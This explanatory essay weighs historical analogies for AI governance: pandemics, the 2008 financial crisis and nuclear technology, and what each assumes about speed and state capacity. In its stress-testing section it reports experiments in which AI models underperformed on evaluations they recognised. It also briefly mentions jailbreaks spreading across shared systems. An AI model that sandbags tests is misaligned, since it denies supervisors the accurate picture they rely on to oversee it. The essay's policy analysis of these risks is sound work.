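# Historical analogies for AI governance: what they assume about speed and state capacity

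## How a historical analogy works in an argument about AI policy

A historical analogy in AI governance is a comparison between artificial intelligence and an earlier episode, used to decide what governments should do about AI. Officials, company heads and scholars have compared AI with nuclear weapons, the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Covid-19 pandemic, globalisation and the spread of electricity. Each of these episodes had its own pace and institutions, and people who accept a comparison tend to assume the same pace and institutions for AI, often without discussing either.

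The fall in software shares in February 2026 is a convenient example because observers described the same few days quite differently. Tech Newsday's *Software shares drop as AI agents rattle investors* (2026) dates the first fall to 3 February and attributes it to the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can draft emails and book travel, and to a new legal tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Software and data companies lost roughly $300 billion in market value in one session. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, lost nearly 20 percent, according to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*.

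The sell-off can be read as an outbreak. InvestmentNews' *AI fears slam software stocks as Anthropic, Apple sharpen competition* used the word "contagion" for the spread of losses from legal software to PayPal, Expedia and Intuit by the afternoon. Reuters' *From Software to Real Estate, U.S. Sectors Under the Grip of AI* reported that by 14 February the losses had reached private credit, property brokers and insurers, and investors were asking "who is next". An official who sees an outbreak will turn to the emergency planners, assume there are days or weeks to act, and ask for monitoring of the next sector in line and perhaps a temporary hold on new releases.

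The same days of selling also look like a bank run. Fortune's *Trillion dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (2026) quotes Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson as saying that the selling "self-perpetuates", because falling prices make other people sell. More than $17.7 billion of loans to US technology companies dropped to distressed prices within four weeks. Under this analogy, the finance ministry and the central bank are responsible for the response, they have until the next market opening to act, and their tools are trading halts and emergency lending.

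The sell-off can also be compared to the announcement of a factory closure. On this reading, investors sold because they expected software to take over work that legal publishers and data firms now charge for. If they were right, employees will lose the most, over several years, and the labour ministry should be preparing retraining and income support.

The share prices don't show which reading is correct. They are also consistent with a fourth reading, that little had happened. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, called the market's fears "extremely overblown" in a note quoted by S&P Global. He argued that many customers would not risk their data by switching so soon.

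### The steps of the argument

An argument by analogy starts from a historical episode, called the source case. The person making the argument names features that AI shares with the source case, then applies a lesson from it to AI, usually that a policy that worked (or failed) in the source case will do the same for AI. A careful version also lists the differences that could keep the lesson from applying.

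A policy lesson carries over from one technology to another only if they share the features that made the policy succeed or fail, however much else they have in common. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, illustrates this by comparing AI with nuclear technology. Both have civilian and military uses, both demand a great deal of expertise and equipment, and some people regard both as a threat to human survival. But efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on physical things that inspectors can watch: fissile material, test explosions and missiles. Secrecy about the underlying knowledge was also necessary, but it was imperfect, and nobody could reverse a leak. The end products of AI development are digital files, so AI differs from nuclear technology in the feature the policy depended on. Vermeer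 concludes that the nuclear model has limited application unless AI turns out to have a comparable physical asset. Advocates of controls on advanced computer chips reply that chips are that asset. Unlike most disputes over whether AI is "really like" the bomb, this reply addresses the feature that determines whether the lesson applies.

Sometimes an analogy gets the history wrong. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by scholars at the Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen, criticizes as too simple the familiar story that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The dates in Vermeer's account support this criticism. The United States first tried to keep a monopoly, the Soviet Union tested its own weapon in 1949, and the non-proliferation treaty came in 1968, twenty-three years after the bombings. Anyone who argues that states will act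 on AI only after a comparable disaster, and will then act promptly, is relying on a sequence that did not occur.

In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that the AI race differs from the Manhattan Project because private fortunes and borrowed money drive it. He cites a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This difference matters for any lesson about how easily a government could halt AI development. Tooze also suspects that people choose historical cases because they ended well, such as the nuclear arms race, which "was managed", and fascism, which "was defeated". This is a conjecture about motives and hard to test, but it does identify a bias in the available cases, since no one could have recorded an episode that left no survivors.

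Not all uses of an analogy need a close match. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz defends such work against the many critics who dismiss it because the two technologies differ so much. Authors also use the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what will not work, and to open ambitious proposals to discussion, and a warning can even depend on the differences. This is a fair defence of the literature, but it does not help someone who proposes to copy an institution, which does require a close match. Hatz also notes two limits that a closer match cannot remove. We cannot observe what would have happened if governments had chosen differently, and a lesson from one case rests on a sample of one.

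How well an analogy works also depends on the question. In 2006 the American senator Ted Stevens was mocked for calling the internet "a series of tubes". Sorelle Friedler and Marc Aidinoff, in Equitable Growth's *Analogies for AI policymaking*, point out that the description works quite well for decisions about cables and jurisdiction over them, but poorly for decisions about privacy or harmful content. They advise policymakers to use several analogies, because relying on only one is misleading, and so is trying to avoid them altogether.

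### The range in use

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI and describes what each one brings to policymakers' attention. They fall under five headings: what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an optimiser, an agent), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what it is for (a weapon, an adviser) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophe). If policymakers treat AI as a product, product-safety law looks like the obvious instrument, although it does not reach risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. If they treat AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, they focus on rival states and proliferation. If they compare it to electricity, they focus on its uses across many industries and on who gains.

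Maas traces the influence of such comparisons through five stages: which inventions attract money and engineers, which academic fields study the effects, which problems reach the political agenda, which policy tools look suitable, and how legislatures and courts apply the law. At the last stage, a court's choice of analogy can determine who is liable. American law shields online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may share in that protection if a court likens the chatbot to a search engine, but is liable for what the chatbot produces if the court regards it as a producer of content. Psychologists have run experiments on the separate question of how far analogies sway opinion.

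Most of the 55 analogies compare AI with a kind of thing. A comparison with a historical episode also brings in a beginning and a sequence of official decisions, some of which came late.

Vermeer's report limits its analogies to four technologies. Nuclear technology posed grave risks, was expensive to enter, and relied on materials that could be controlled. The internet posed no overt threat to safety at first, and its designers developed it under norms of open collaboration. Encryption serves mostly as a warning. American export restrictions probably limited the spread of strong encryption products but did not keep them from determined users, and weakened standards left over from the restrictions were still causing security flaws in 2023. In genetic engineering, scientists voluntarily halted certain experiments in the 1970s until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safeguards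 in 1975.

Vermeer matches different precedents to different kinds of AI. AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets may suit an international regime like the nuclear one. AI with minimal risks may suit the internet's model, and AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain may suit that of genetic engineering. This is more useful than choosing one precedent, because readers learn which facts to look for. Vermeer compares the cost of entry, control over assets, main uses, security risks and agreement about those risks. The list, which Vermeer presents as partial, omits how fast the harm arrives and whether a government can do anything about it, both of which matter a good deal in an emergency.

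### Speed and state capacity

"Fast" can refer to at least three intervals. Onset time is how long a problem takes to grow from its first effects to serious harm. Recognition time is how long it takes for those with power to act to accept that the problem is real. Response time runs from recognition to a measure that has an effect. If the first two clocks start together, a government acts in time only when

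recognition time + response time < onset time.

Suppose a new law takes three years to pass and take effect. If job losses build up over ten years, ministers can take almost seven years to accept that there is a problem and still act in time. But a new law can't stop a bank run that lasts a day, however quickly ministers recognise the danger, so only existing powers will help.

The intervals affect one another, and a slow problem is not necessarily an easier one. In *AI opportunity and challenge demands intergovernmental focus*, Andrew Henderson of the law firm Pinsent Masons observes that governments acted when banks were failing in 2008 and when Covid-19 spread, but that they delay or dilute their response when trouble comes on gradually. This is a practitioner's impression, with no count of cases, but it is plausible that gradual harm lengthens recognition time because no single day forces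 a decision. AI may also lengthen recognition time because incidents can be difficult to attribute to it. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* lists this difficulty among the problems an emergency plan would have to solve, along with systems that operate faster than people can respond.

A "slow" AI takeoff would still be fast by the standards of most legislatures. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, an early use of the pandemic comparison, adopts the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

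Response time depends largely on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. State capacity has five parts: money, legal authority, skilled staff, information and coordination. Strength in one does not make up for the lack of another, as the case of the first gene-edited babies shows. Scientists had the necessary editing tool by 2013, and within about two years some were calling for a moratorium on its use in human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the births anyway. China had legal authority over the work, which broke ministry regulations and later led to a three-year prison sentence. Vermeer notes that other researchers had known of the project and did not stop it, so the information existed but did not lead to action in time.

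Standing capacity is what a government has before an emergency, and surge capacity is what it can add during one. A treasury can borrow within days, as governments did to pay furloughed workers during the pandemic, but experienced inspectors take years to train, and a regulator that has never collected data from an industry will not have last year's figures. Chatham House, the London policy institute, similarly recommends using technical networks that exist before a crisis, with established contacts and regular meetings, because they bring trust. The shorter the onset time, the more a government must rely on standing capacity.

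### What the five comparisons assume

Each of the five comparisons has recognisable advocates. Chatham House draws lessons for AI from the responses to the financial crisis, which it calls interventionist, and to Covid-19, which it calls improvised. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares AI with globalisation in *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again* (2026). He finds the same fear for jobs, uneven gains and sense that nobody can stop it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The proceedings of a 2024 workshop, *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, place AI beside electricity and the steam engine as a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy that changes how people organise work.

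The table lists the assumptions people usually make when they adopt each comparison. The historical record does not support all of them.

| Comparison | Onset time | State capacity | Typical tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Days to weeks | Thin standing capacity, large surge | Early-warning monitoring, temporary restrictions, emergency spending |
| Financial crisis | Years of hidden build-up, then hours or days | Strong standing capacity in central banks and supervisors | Disclosure, stress tests, capital buffers, emergency lending |
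| Globalisation | Years to decades | Ordinary tax, welfare and trade administration | Retraining, income support, trade barriers |
| Nuclear technology | Years to build a weapon, minutes to use one | Very strong: state ownership, secrecy, inspectors | Control of materials, licences, inspections, treaties |
| Electricity | Decades | Modest at first, growing with the industry | Technical standards, safety codes, regulation of utilities |

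### Three claims about AI and finance

The financial comparison needs separate treatment because three different claims use its vocabulary. The first is that AI resembles finance. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs argues that regulators before 2008 could not see where the risks lay, that later reforms forced disclosure on derivatives markets, and that governments should build in the same visibility for AI in advance. This claim is an analogy, so the way to test it is to check whether AI companies share the features that made disclosure useful in finance.

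According to the post, the parallel is no longer hypothetical, because the OECD and the Financial Stability Board have named AI as a possible channel for systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads through connected institutions and brings down the whole system. This is the second claim, a causal one, that AI could cause a financial crisis. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told American bank regulators in June 2026 that with AI agents the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 could have taken seconds rather than hours, Banking Dive reported. In November the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that agents might notice signs of strain at a bank and move deposits automatically. He added that generative AI was not yet in wide use for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The experts in Crosman's *AI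 agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) doubt that deposits will move like this any time soon, because of technical obstacles and because most depositors seldom switch banks. Evidence about agents and depositors will settle that dispute, whether or not an AI company is like a bank.

The third claim is that AI shares are a bubble. *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, compared the investment boom with three earlier ones, in canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and internet companies at the end of the 1990s. These comparisons support a claim about whether future profits will justify what investors have paid, but they offer no model for governing the technology.

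The second and third claims can overlap. Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, noted that funding for AI was spreading from shares into debt, so a change of mood could force funds to sell and deepen the losses. The first claim is independent of both. Kedrosky (2026) observes in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* that earlier waves of building, from canals to fibre optics, brought investors massive losses but often left behind something useful. If AI follows that pattern, a crash would ruin shareholders while the models stayed in use, and the case for or against supervising AI companies like banks would change little.

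## AI as a pandemic

The best-known comparison of AI with Covid-19 comes from Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. In February 2026, days after software shares first fell, he published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening". *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, a critique by Pavón, puts its readership at more than 70 million. In the abridged version that ran in Fortune, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Shumer asks readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. About three weeks later, the whole world had changed. Shumer believes that AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

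His evidence comes mostly from his own work. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished software that the AI has already tested. He expects lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience, and repeats a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He advises individuals to pay for the best models, practise for an hour a day, save money and be careful about debt. He asks nothing of governments, so anyone who wants to base a policy on the comparison has to make that argument themselves.

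### Why delay looks so expensive

The policy argument starts from how exponential growth looks to someone living through it. If cases double every *d* days, a starting number *N*₀ grows after *t* days to

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Suppose a city has 100 cases and the number doubles every three days. During a three-week delay, the number doubles seven times and reaches 12,800, with half of those cases appearing in the last three days. An official who judged by the number of sick people would have seen little reason to act until shortly before the end of the three weeks.

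Supporters of early action also argue that officials can usually lift an early measure that proves mistaken, whereas waiting too long leaves them with a problem many times larger, which needs harsher measures to control. The British experience supports this. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on the UK Covid-19 inquiry's findings about political decisions, the inquiry's chair, Hallett, concludes that the national lockdown might have been shorter, and conceivably unnecessary, if the government had introduced its milder restrictions sooner. She also reports an estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, or 48 percent of the total.

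That estimate is smaller than the simple formula would suggest. With a three-day doubling time, a week's delay multiplies cases by five, so by that formula acting a week earlier would have prevented about 80 percent of deaths. The estimate is lower probably because the milder restrictions had already slowed the virus that week. Even so, 23,000 is a very large number of deaths to result from a seven-day delay.

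How much of this applies to AI depends on the doubling time. According to *Something Big Is Happening*, the longer original of Shumer's essay, the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months. The table applies the formula to both kinds of growth.

| Doubling time | Growth during a three-week delay | Growth during a three-year delay | Time for seven doublings |
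|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (the example above) | 128 times | More cases than there are people | 3 weeks |
| 4 months (AI task length, fast estimate) | 1.13 times | 512 times | 28 months |
| 7 months (AI task length, slow estimate) | 1.07 times | 35 times | 49 months |

On these figures, a three-week delay hardly matters for AI, so the pandemic comparison doesn't justify skipping a month of consultation. A three-year delay, which is ordinary for a major law, matters a great deal. But the length of the tasks AI can complete is a weaker guide to harm than the number of infections. Each new infection carried a roughly known risk of death, whereas nobody knows how much harm, if any, follows when AI can complete tasks twice as long.

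### The response in 2020

Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual clusters of pneumonia in late December 2019. The emergency committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) first met about the outbreak on 22 January 2020, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 30 January. The WHO later set up an independent panel, which found that it should have declared the emergency at the first meeting, Medical Brief reported. Most governments waited another month after the declaration. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month", according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, and Hallett uses the same phrase about the United Kingdom.

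In March 2020 governments did a lot quickly. Italy locked down nationally on 9 March, and the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. The British government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. By that day 174 countries, territories and areas had travel restrictions, according to International Organisation for Migration figures cited in *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. On 27 March the United States enacted the CARES Act, a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion. American regulators authorised their first Covid-19 vaccine on 11 December, 316 days after the WHO's emergency declaration.

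Detection was one of the slowest parts of Britain's response. Britain had a reliable test in January, but it had too little coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely and stopped community testing in March, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, which reported the inquiry's findings on testing. Ministers therefore had little data while infections were multiplying. It became clear only by 13 March that the true number of cases was several times the earlier estimate, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. Weak standing capacity for information had lengthened recognition time.

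Buying equipment went badly for a different reason. Britain's Covid inquiry found that the government had money, but poor planning delayed protective clothing, ventilators and tests and wasted billions of pounds (*Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE*, 2026). One of the inquiry's proposed remedies is a permanent pool of officials trained in emergency procurement (Dunton, *Covid Inquiry*, 2026).

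Vaccines were the main success of Britain's pandemic response. Britain delivered one to the public within a year of its first case and gave 132 million doses in 2021, according to Rayo's *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a “success story”*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* credits a temporary Vaccine Taskforce, a flexible regulator, existing research infrastructure and expert networks, and the government's willingness to fund development before anyone knew whether it would succeed. The taskforce was surge capacity, and it worked quickly because it had laboratories, trial networks and a skilled regulator to work with, while the buyers of protective clothing had much less to build on.

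Better information did not always bring faster decisions. By autumn 2020 the four governments of the United Kingdom had more tests, better data and ample warning of a second wave. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October to tighten restrictions but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Scotland, by contrast, imposed strict local measures quickly and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. Delays like the one in Wales are a problem for proposals that rely on monitoring AI and assume that governments will act on what they learn.

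### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

Countries were slow to coordinate during the emergency and have been slow to agree on rules for the next one. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the emergency declaration. Many of the duties in the text are qualified (WHO, 2025). Each party "shall" develop plans for prevention and surveillance, but "subject to the availability of resources", and must strengthen its health system "within the means and resources at its disposal". The duties to assess its own preparedness and report on it periodically are firmer, but the body that will review those reports must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations.

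The Agreement gives the WHO no authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Once the Agreement has been in force for a state for two years, that state can give notice to withdraw, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice.

The Agreement's most concrete promise is that, in a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they are produced. Manufacturers would donate at least 10 percent of production, and the WHO could buy the rest of its share at affordable prices. Contracts with the WHO would bind manufacturers to these terms. In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. The details belong in an annex that member states have yet to finish, and the Agreement can't open for signature until the Assembly adopts that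 annex. It then needs sixty ratifications to take effect. The Assembly extended the negotiations in May 2026 (WHO, *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026), and in November member states said they were aiming for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

Almost seven years after the emergency declaration, the Agreement binds no state. As with nuclear non-proliferation, the disaster did not quickly lead to a treaty. The Agreement's central exchange could still be useful for AI, since countries might share incident data more readily if they received defensive tools in return.

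### Tools borrowed from public health

Early-warning monitoring is the most obvious tool to copy. Health agencies count cases and test people who don't feel ill. For AI, a government office could test each frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) for abilities such as breaking into computer networks, both before release and when the developer adds new tools. The office could also collect figures on AI-assisted fraud and intrusions from banks, hospitals and insurers, but it would need to start before an emergency. The British experience in autumn 2020 suggests that governments should also decide in advance which result triggers which action.

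The International Health Regulations of 2005 provide a binding model for incident reporting. Most countries have agreed to report an event of possible international significance within 24 hours of determining that it exists. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* explains that prompt reporting depends on a state's capacity to detect an outbreak and its willingness to tell others. An AI version would require companies to report incidents to a national office, which would warn its counterparts abroad and other users of the same model.

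The health rules have two weaknesses that an AI version would need to avoid. Their reporting deadline runs only from when a government determines that an event exists, so a government can investigate slowly without missing it. AI's part in an incident may stay unclear for weeks, so a deadline that runs from reasonable suspicion would work better. The second weakness is that reporting a threat can harm a country's economy, because other countries may respond with travel and trade restrictions. The rules discourage unwarranted restrictions, yet most of the world closed its borders at least partly in 2020, and scholars disagree about whether this broke the rules. An AI company that expects a report to bring lawsuits and lost customers has a similar reason to keep quiet, so a reporting law would need to protect those who report and penalise those who don't.

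Emergency powers would let officials order a developer to withdraw a model, or order a cloud provider to cut off a dangerous customer. Without a law written for the purpose, the authority to do this may be missing or scattered among several agencies. In 2020, Britain relied on existing public health law instead of the Civil Contingencies Act, its general emergency statute. Hallett finds that this allowed rapid action but also fragmented decisions, reduced parliamentary scrutiny and confused the public. Hallett recommends time limits on emergency powers and regular reports on their use. A law for AI could follow that advice by specifying what triggers the powers, who decides, what orders that person may give and when the orders expire. Even a well-drafted order could not recall a model that people have already downloaded.

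For downloaded models, governments would have to rely on defences, which they could pay for in advance. Governments covered part of the risk that a vaccine would fail, so companies could start work sooner. A government could similarly promise to buy software that repairs flaws in hospital systems or detects cloned voices, if it passes a published test. Designing the test would be difficult. A vaccine trial can compare infections in two groups, but there is no equivalent for an attack that nobody has seen yet. Attackers also adapt, as viruses do. The British inquiry notes that advisers repeatedly identified a variant able to escape immunity as the biggest strategic risk, but the governments had no detailed plan for one.

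Stockpiles for an AI emergency would include offline backups, spare computing capacity and paper procedures that a hospital could use for a week. Drills would show whether they work. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. No AI system caused it, but a drill could start with a similar outage, before officials know whether AI is involved, and make them decide who may order a shutdown. The drill should also cover how to end a shutdown, since none of Britain's four governments had a strategy for leaving the first Covid lockdown when they entered it. Backups and drills depend least of all these tools on the pandemic comparison being right, because they are also useful in an ordinary outage.

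### Objections and replies

*Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026) accepts that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but calls the tone and other conclusions of Shumer's essay irresponsible. Other critics explain where they think the pandemic comparison goes wrong.

Pavón objects that Covid was "fast, biological, and indifferent to human institutions", while AI reaches people through markets, procurement, regulation and liability. Shumer partly agrees, since he tells readers that licensed professions and heavily regulated industries will have more time. Pavón overstates the contrast, because Scotland's experience in autumn 2020 shows that institutions did affect how far the virus spread. But he is right that governments can slow AI in ways they could never slow a virus, such as refusing to buy a system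 or making its seller liable for the damage it does.

The events of 2026 mostly support Pavón on speed. Ten months after the essay, nothing had reorganised daily life as three weeks in 2020 did. Shumer also predicted, more cautiously, that the capability for massive disruption could arrive by the end of the year and would then take time to work through the economy. That may prove correct, but it describes a slower process than his opening lines do. His critics' argument is weaker for people who never chose to use AI. AI-written fraud can harm people who don't use AI themselves, and the February sell-off hit software shareholders before most customers could have switched to an alternative. The objection therefore works well against predictions of a sudden collapse in employment, but less well against warnings about misuse or financial panic.

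Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objects that Covid cases did not keep growing exponentially. They followed a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off as the virus runs out of people to infect. In its standard form,

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the ceiling. While *N* is a small fraction of *K*, the term in brackets is close to one and the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Knowing that growth must stop is therefore little help to a government that doesn't know the ceiling, or that knows it and finds it intolerable. British ministers had a reasonable worst case in which up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus. Nor did the first wave recede because the virus had run out of people. Restrictions and changes in behaviour brought it down, and cases rose again when these weakened.

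Coogan thinks AI's capabilities have enormous room to grow and does not expect them to level off soon. He expects society to experience this growth as a series of S-shaped curves, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust. AI capabilities kept improving through 2026 with no sign of a plateau, so the mathematical objection has not weakened the case for preparing. His argument about bottlenecks has held up better, for the same reasons as Pavón's.

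Coogan also argues that AI will not affect everyone alike. Anyone could catch Covid, but patients still want a human surgeon, and parents aren't ready to leave their children with a robot. He calls AI "reverse COVID" because the people with the most physical, face-to-face jobs have the least to worry about. He also cites a monthly report showing that American employers added 130,000 jobs, twice the 65,000 economists had expected. One month's hiring is weak evidence, and Covid's effects were uneven too. Older people, disabled people and some ethnic minorities faced a higher risk of death, and the British inquiry criticises the four governments for giving too little thought to them. The unevenness of AI's effects on work is a good reason to help particular occupations instead of imposing general restrictions, but it doesn't justify waiting, since a government can identify the most exposed groups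 in advance.

The last objection is that emergency powers can outlast the emergency. In Britain the final Covid restrictions ended in May 2022, more than two years after the first. The usual reply is to write an expiry date into the law, so that ministers must ask parliament for any extension. This worked tolerably for a disease because falling hospital admissions and widespread vaccination gave everyone a visible reason to stop. An AI emergency might offer no such reason, because a dangerous model that people have copied remains available and the next one may be more capable. A minister could plausibly ask for an extension every time. Nothing that happened in 2026 answers this objection. It is a reason to keep emergency orders narrow, for example by limiting each to a named model and a few weeks, and to deal with lasting dangers through ordinary legislation.

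## AI as a financial crisis

In the pandemic comparison, governments can build much of what they need after the emergency has begun. People who compare AI with the financial crisis of 2007–08 expect governments to have less time. They think risk can grow for years inside private companies that compete with and depend on each other, without anyone outside seeing all of it, and that the system can then fail within days. Only institutions that already have money, staff and legal powers could act that quickly.

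AI companies fit much of this description. Wagman (2026) argues in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that a company that slows down while its rivals carry on loses ground without making anyone safer. Outsiders also see little of what the companies do with their best models. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that developers often use their most capable models internally before release, while product rules apply mainly at release. The companies also share cloud providers, model designs and software tools, so a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that works on one system may work on others before any company has finished its own review. Ramzanali (2026) describes financial ties as well in *After the AI Crash*, with chipmakers and cloud companies investing in AI developers that then spend the money on their investors' products.

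An inspector who checks each developer separately can miss these connections. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of a serious security failure this year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the failures could come only from a flaw in a tool all five share, and that flaw would make them all fail together, the chance is 1 in 10. The inspector would report 10 percent for each developer in both cases.

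Macroprudential regulation targets systemic risk, meaning risk to the financial system as a whole rather than to individual firms. Mehta observes that most AI safety policies, by contrast, still deal with single models or single release decisions.

### The crisis of 2008

Before 2008, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who could not afford them. Banks bundled the loans into securities and sold them around the world, and the insurer AIG promised to cover losses on many of them. Investment banks held large amounts of these securities and paid for them with short-term loans, some of which they had to renew daily. When house prices fell, lenders could not tell which banks had the worst losses, so they cut lending to several at once.

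| Date | Event | Time from Lehman's failure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2008 | JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy the investment bank Bear Stearns, with financing from the Federal Reserve | Six months before |
| 15 September 2008 | The investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy | – |
| 16 September 2008 | The Federal Reserve agrees to lend AIG up to $85 billion | 1 day |
| 19 September 2008 | The Treasury guarantees money-market funds, which savers had begun to flee | 4 days |
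| 29 September 2008 | The House of Representatives rejects the bank rescue bill | 14 days |
| 3 October 2008 | Congress passes a revised rescue law worth $700 billion, and the president signs it | 18 days |
| 21 July 2010 | The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform of financial regulation, becomes law | 22 months |

Congress could pass the rescue in 18 days because the bill mostly just gave the Treasury money. The Treasury's first draft was three pages long. Delay also did immediate and public harm. On the day the House voted no, the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9 percent, and within the week enough members changed their minds to pass the bill.

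Reform required legislators to answer harder questions: which businesses a bank could be in, how derivatives should trade and which agency would supervise whom. Each answer threatened companies that could afford lobbyists. By then the panic was over, so legislators were no longer under pressure from falling markets to vote. The Dodd-Frank Act came to more than 800 pages and left regulators to write hundreds of further rules.

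Even 18 days would have been too long if the authorities had not already had some powers to act. A provision from the 1930s allowed the Federal Reserve to lend to almost any business in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and it used this provision to lend to AIG. The Treasury backed its guarantee of money-market funds with a reserve that Congress had created in 1934 to steady the dollar. The agency that insures American bank deposits could close a failed bank over a weekend and reopen it on Monday under a new owner. Nobody had a similar power over an investment bank or an insurance group, so the authorities had to improvise with Bear Stearns and AIG.

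This record fits Chatham House's general finding that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. The comparison also assumes a lot of existing state capacity, because in 2008 the officials with emergency powers had held them for decades and already knew the firms they were dealing with.

### The tools and their AI versions

After the crisis, regulators strengthened or added several tools, and most proposals for AI borrow from this collection.

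A stress test estimates whether a bank would survive an event worse than anything in its recent experience. American supervisors describe a hypothetical severe recession and calculate how much capital each large bank would have left afterward. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also describes the reverse stress test, which starts from the bank's failure and works back to the conditions that could cause it. The reverse form suits AI agents better because nobody can list every dangerous scenario in advance. A supervisor might start with several hospitals losing their records on the same day, then ask developers and cloud companies what combination of software flaw, agent permissions and shared supplier would produce that result.

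Mehta cites experiments in which AI models underperformed on evaluations they recognised. This problem has no close counterpart in banking because a loan portfolio can't recognise a test, although bankers before 2008 did design mortgage securities around the rating agencies' known methods. Supervisors would need to keep some AI tests secret to prevent similar gaming.

Circuit breakers stop trading when prices fall too far. American exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 drops 7 percent in a day, again at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. The pause gives traders time to check what has happened. An AI developer could similarly agree in advance to cut a model's network access when the model passes some limit. Mehta proposes a similar rule, under which controls tighten at once if an evaluation crosses a declared danger threshold, without waiting for slower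 indicators. But AI has no equivalent of the public index that everyone trusts or the switch that stops every trade, and a halt could interrupt a hospital that relies on the model. A workable AI version would probably stop one kind of activity, such as an agent opening new network connections, and leave the rest running.

Banks whose failure could damage the world economy have extra duties above a size threshold. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, identified the first such group in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The list of 25 November 2026 has 29 banks, as reported in Chinese by 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). Regulators sort the banks into five tiers by scoring their size, connections, complexity, cross-border business and how hard they would be to replace. The extra capital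 requirement rises from 1 percent in the lowest tier to 2 percent in the third. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the fourth tier, and the top tier is empty. In 2026, BNP Paribas moved up a tier and Japan's MUFG moved down.

Mehta would create a similar category of "systemically important AI institutions", chosen for their capabilities, computing power and role in other companies' products. The closest existing rule is in the European Union's AI Act, which places additional duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A threshold is easy to copy because only a few companies build frontier models, but it works less well when danger does not depend on size. The failure of one small bank seldom threatens the financial system, whereas a small developer could release a model that helps criminals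 everywhere.

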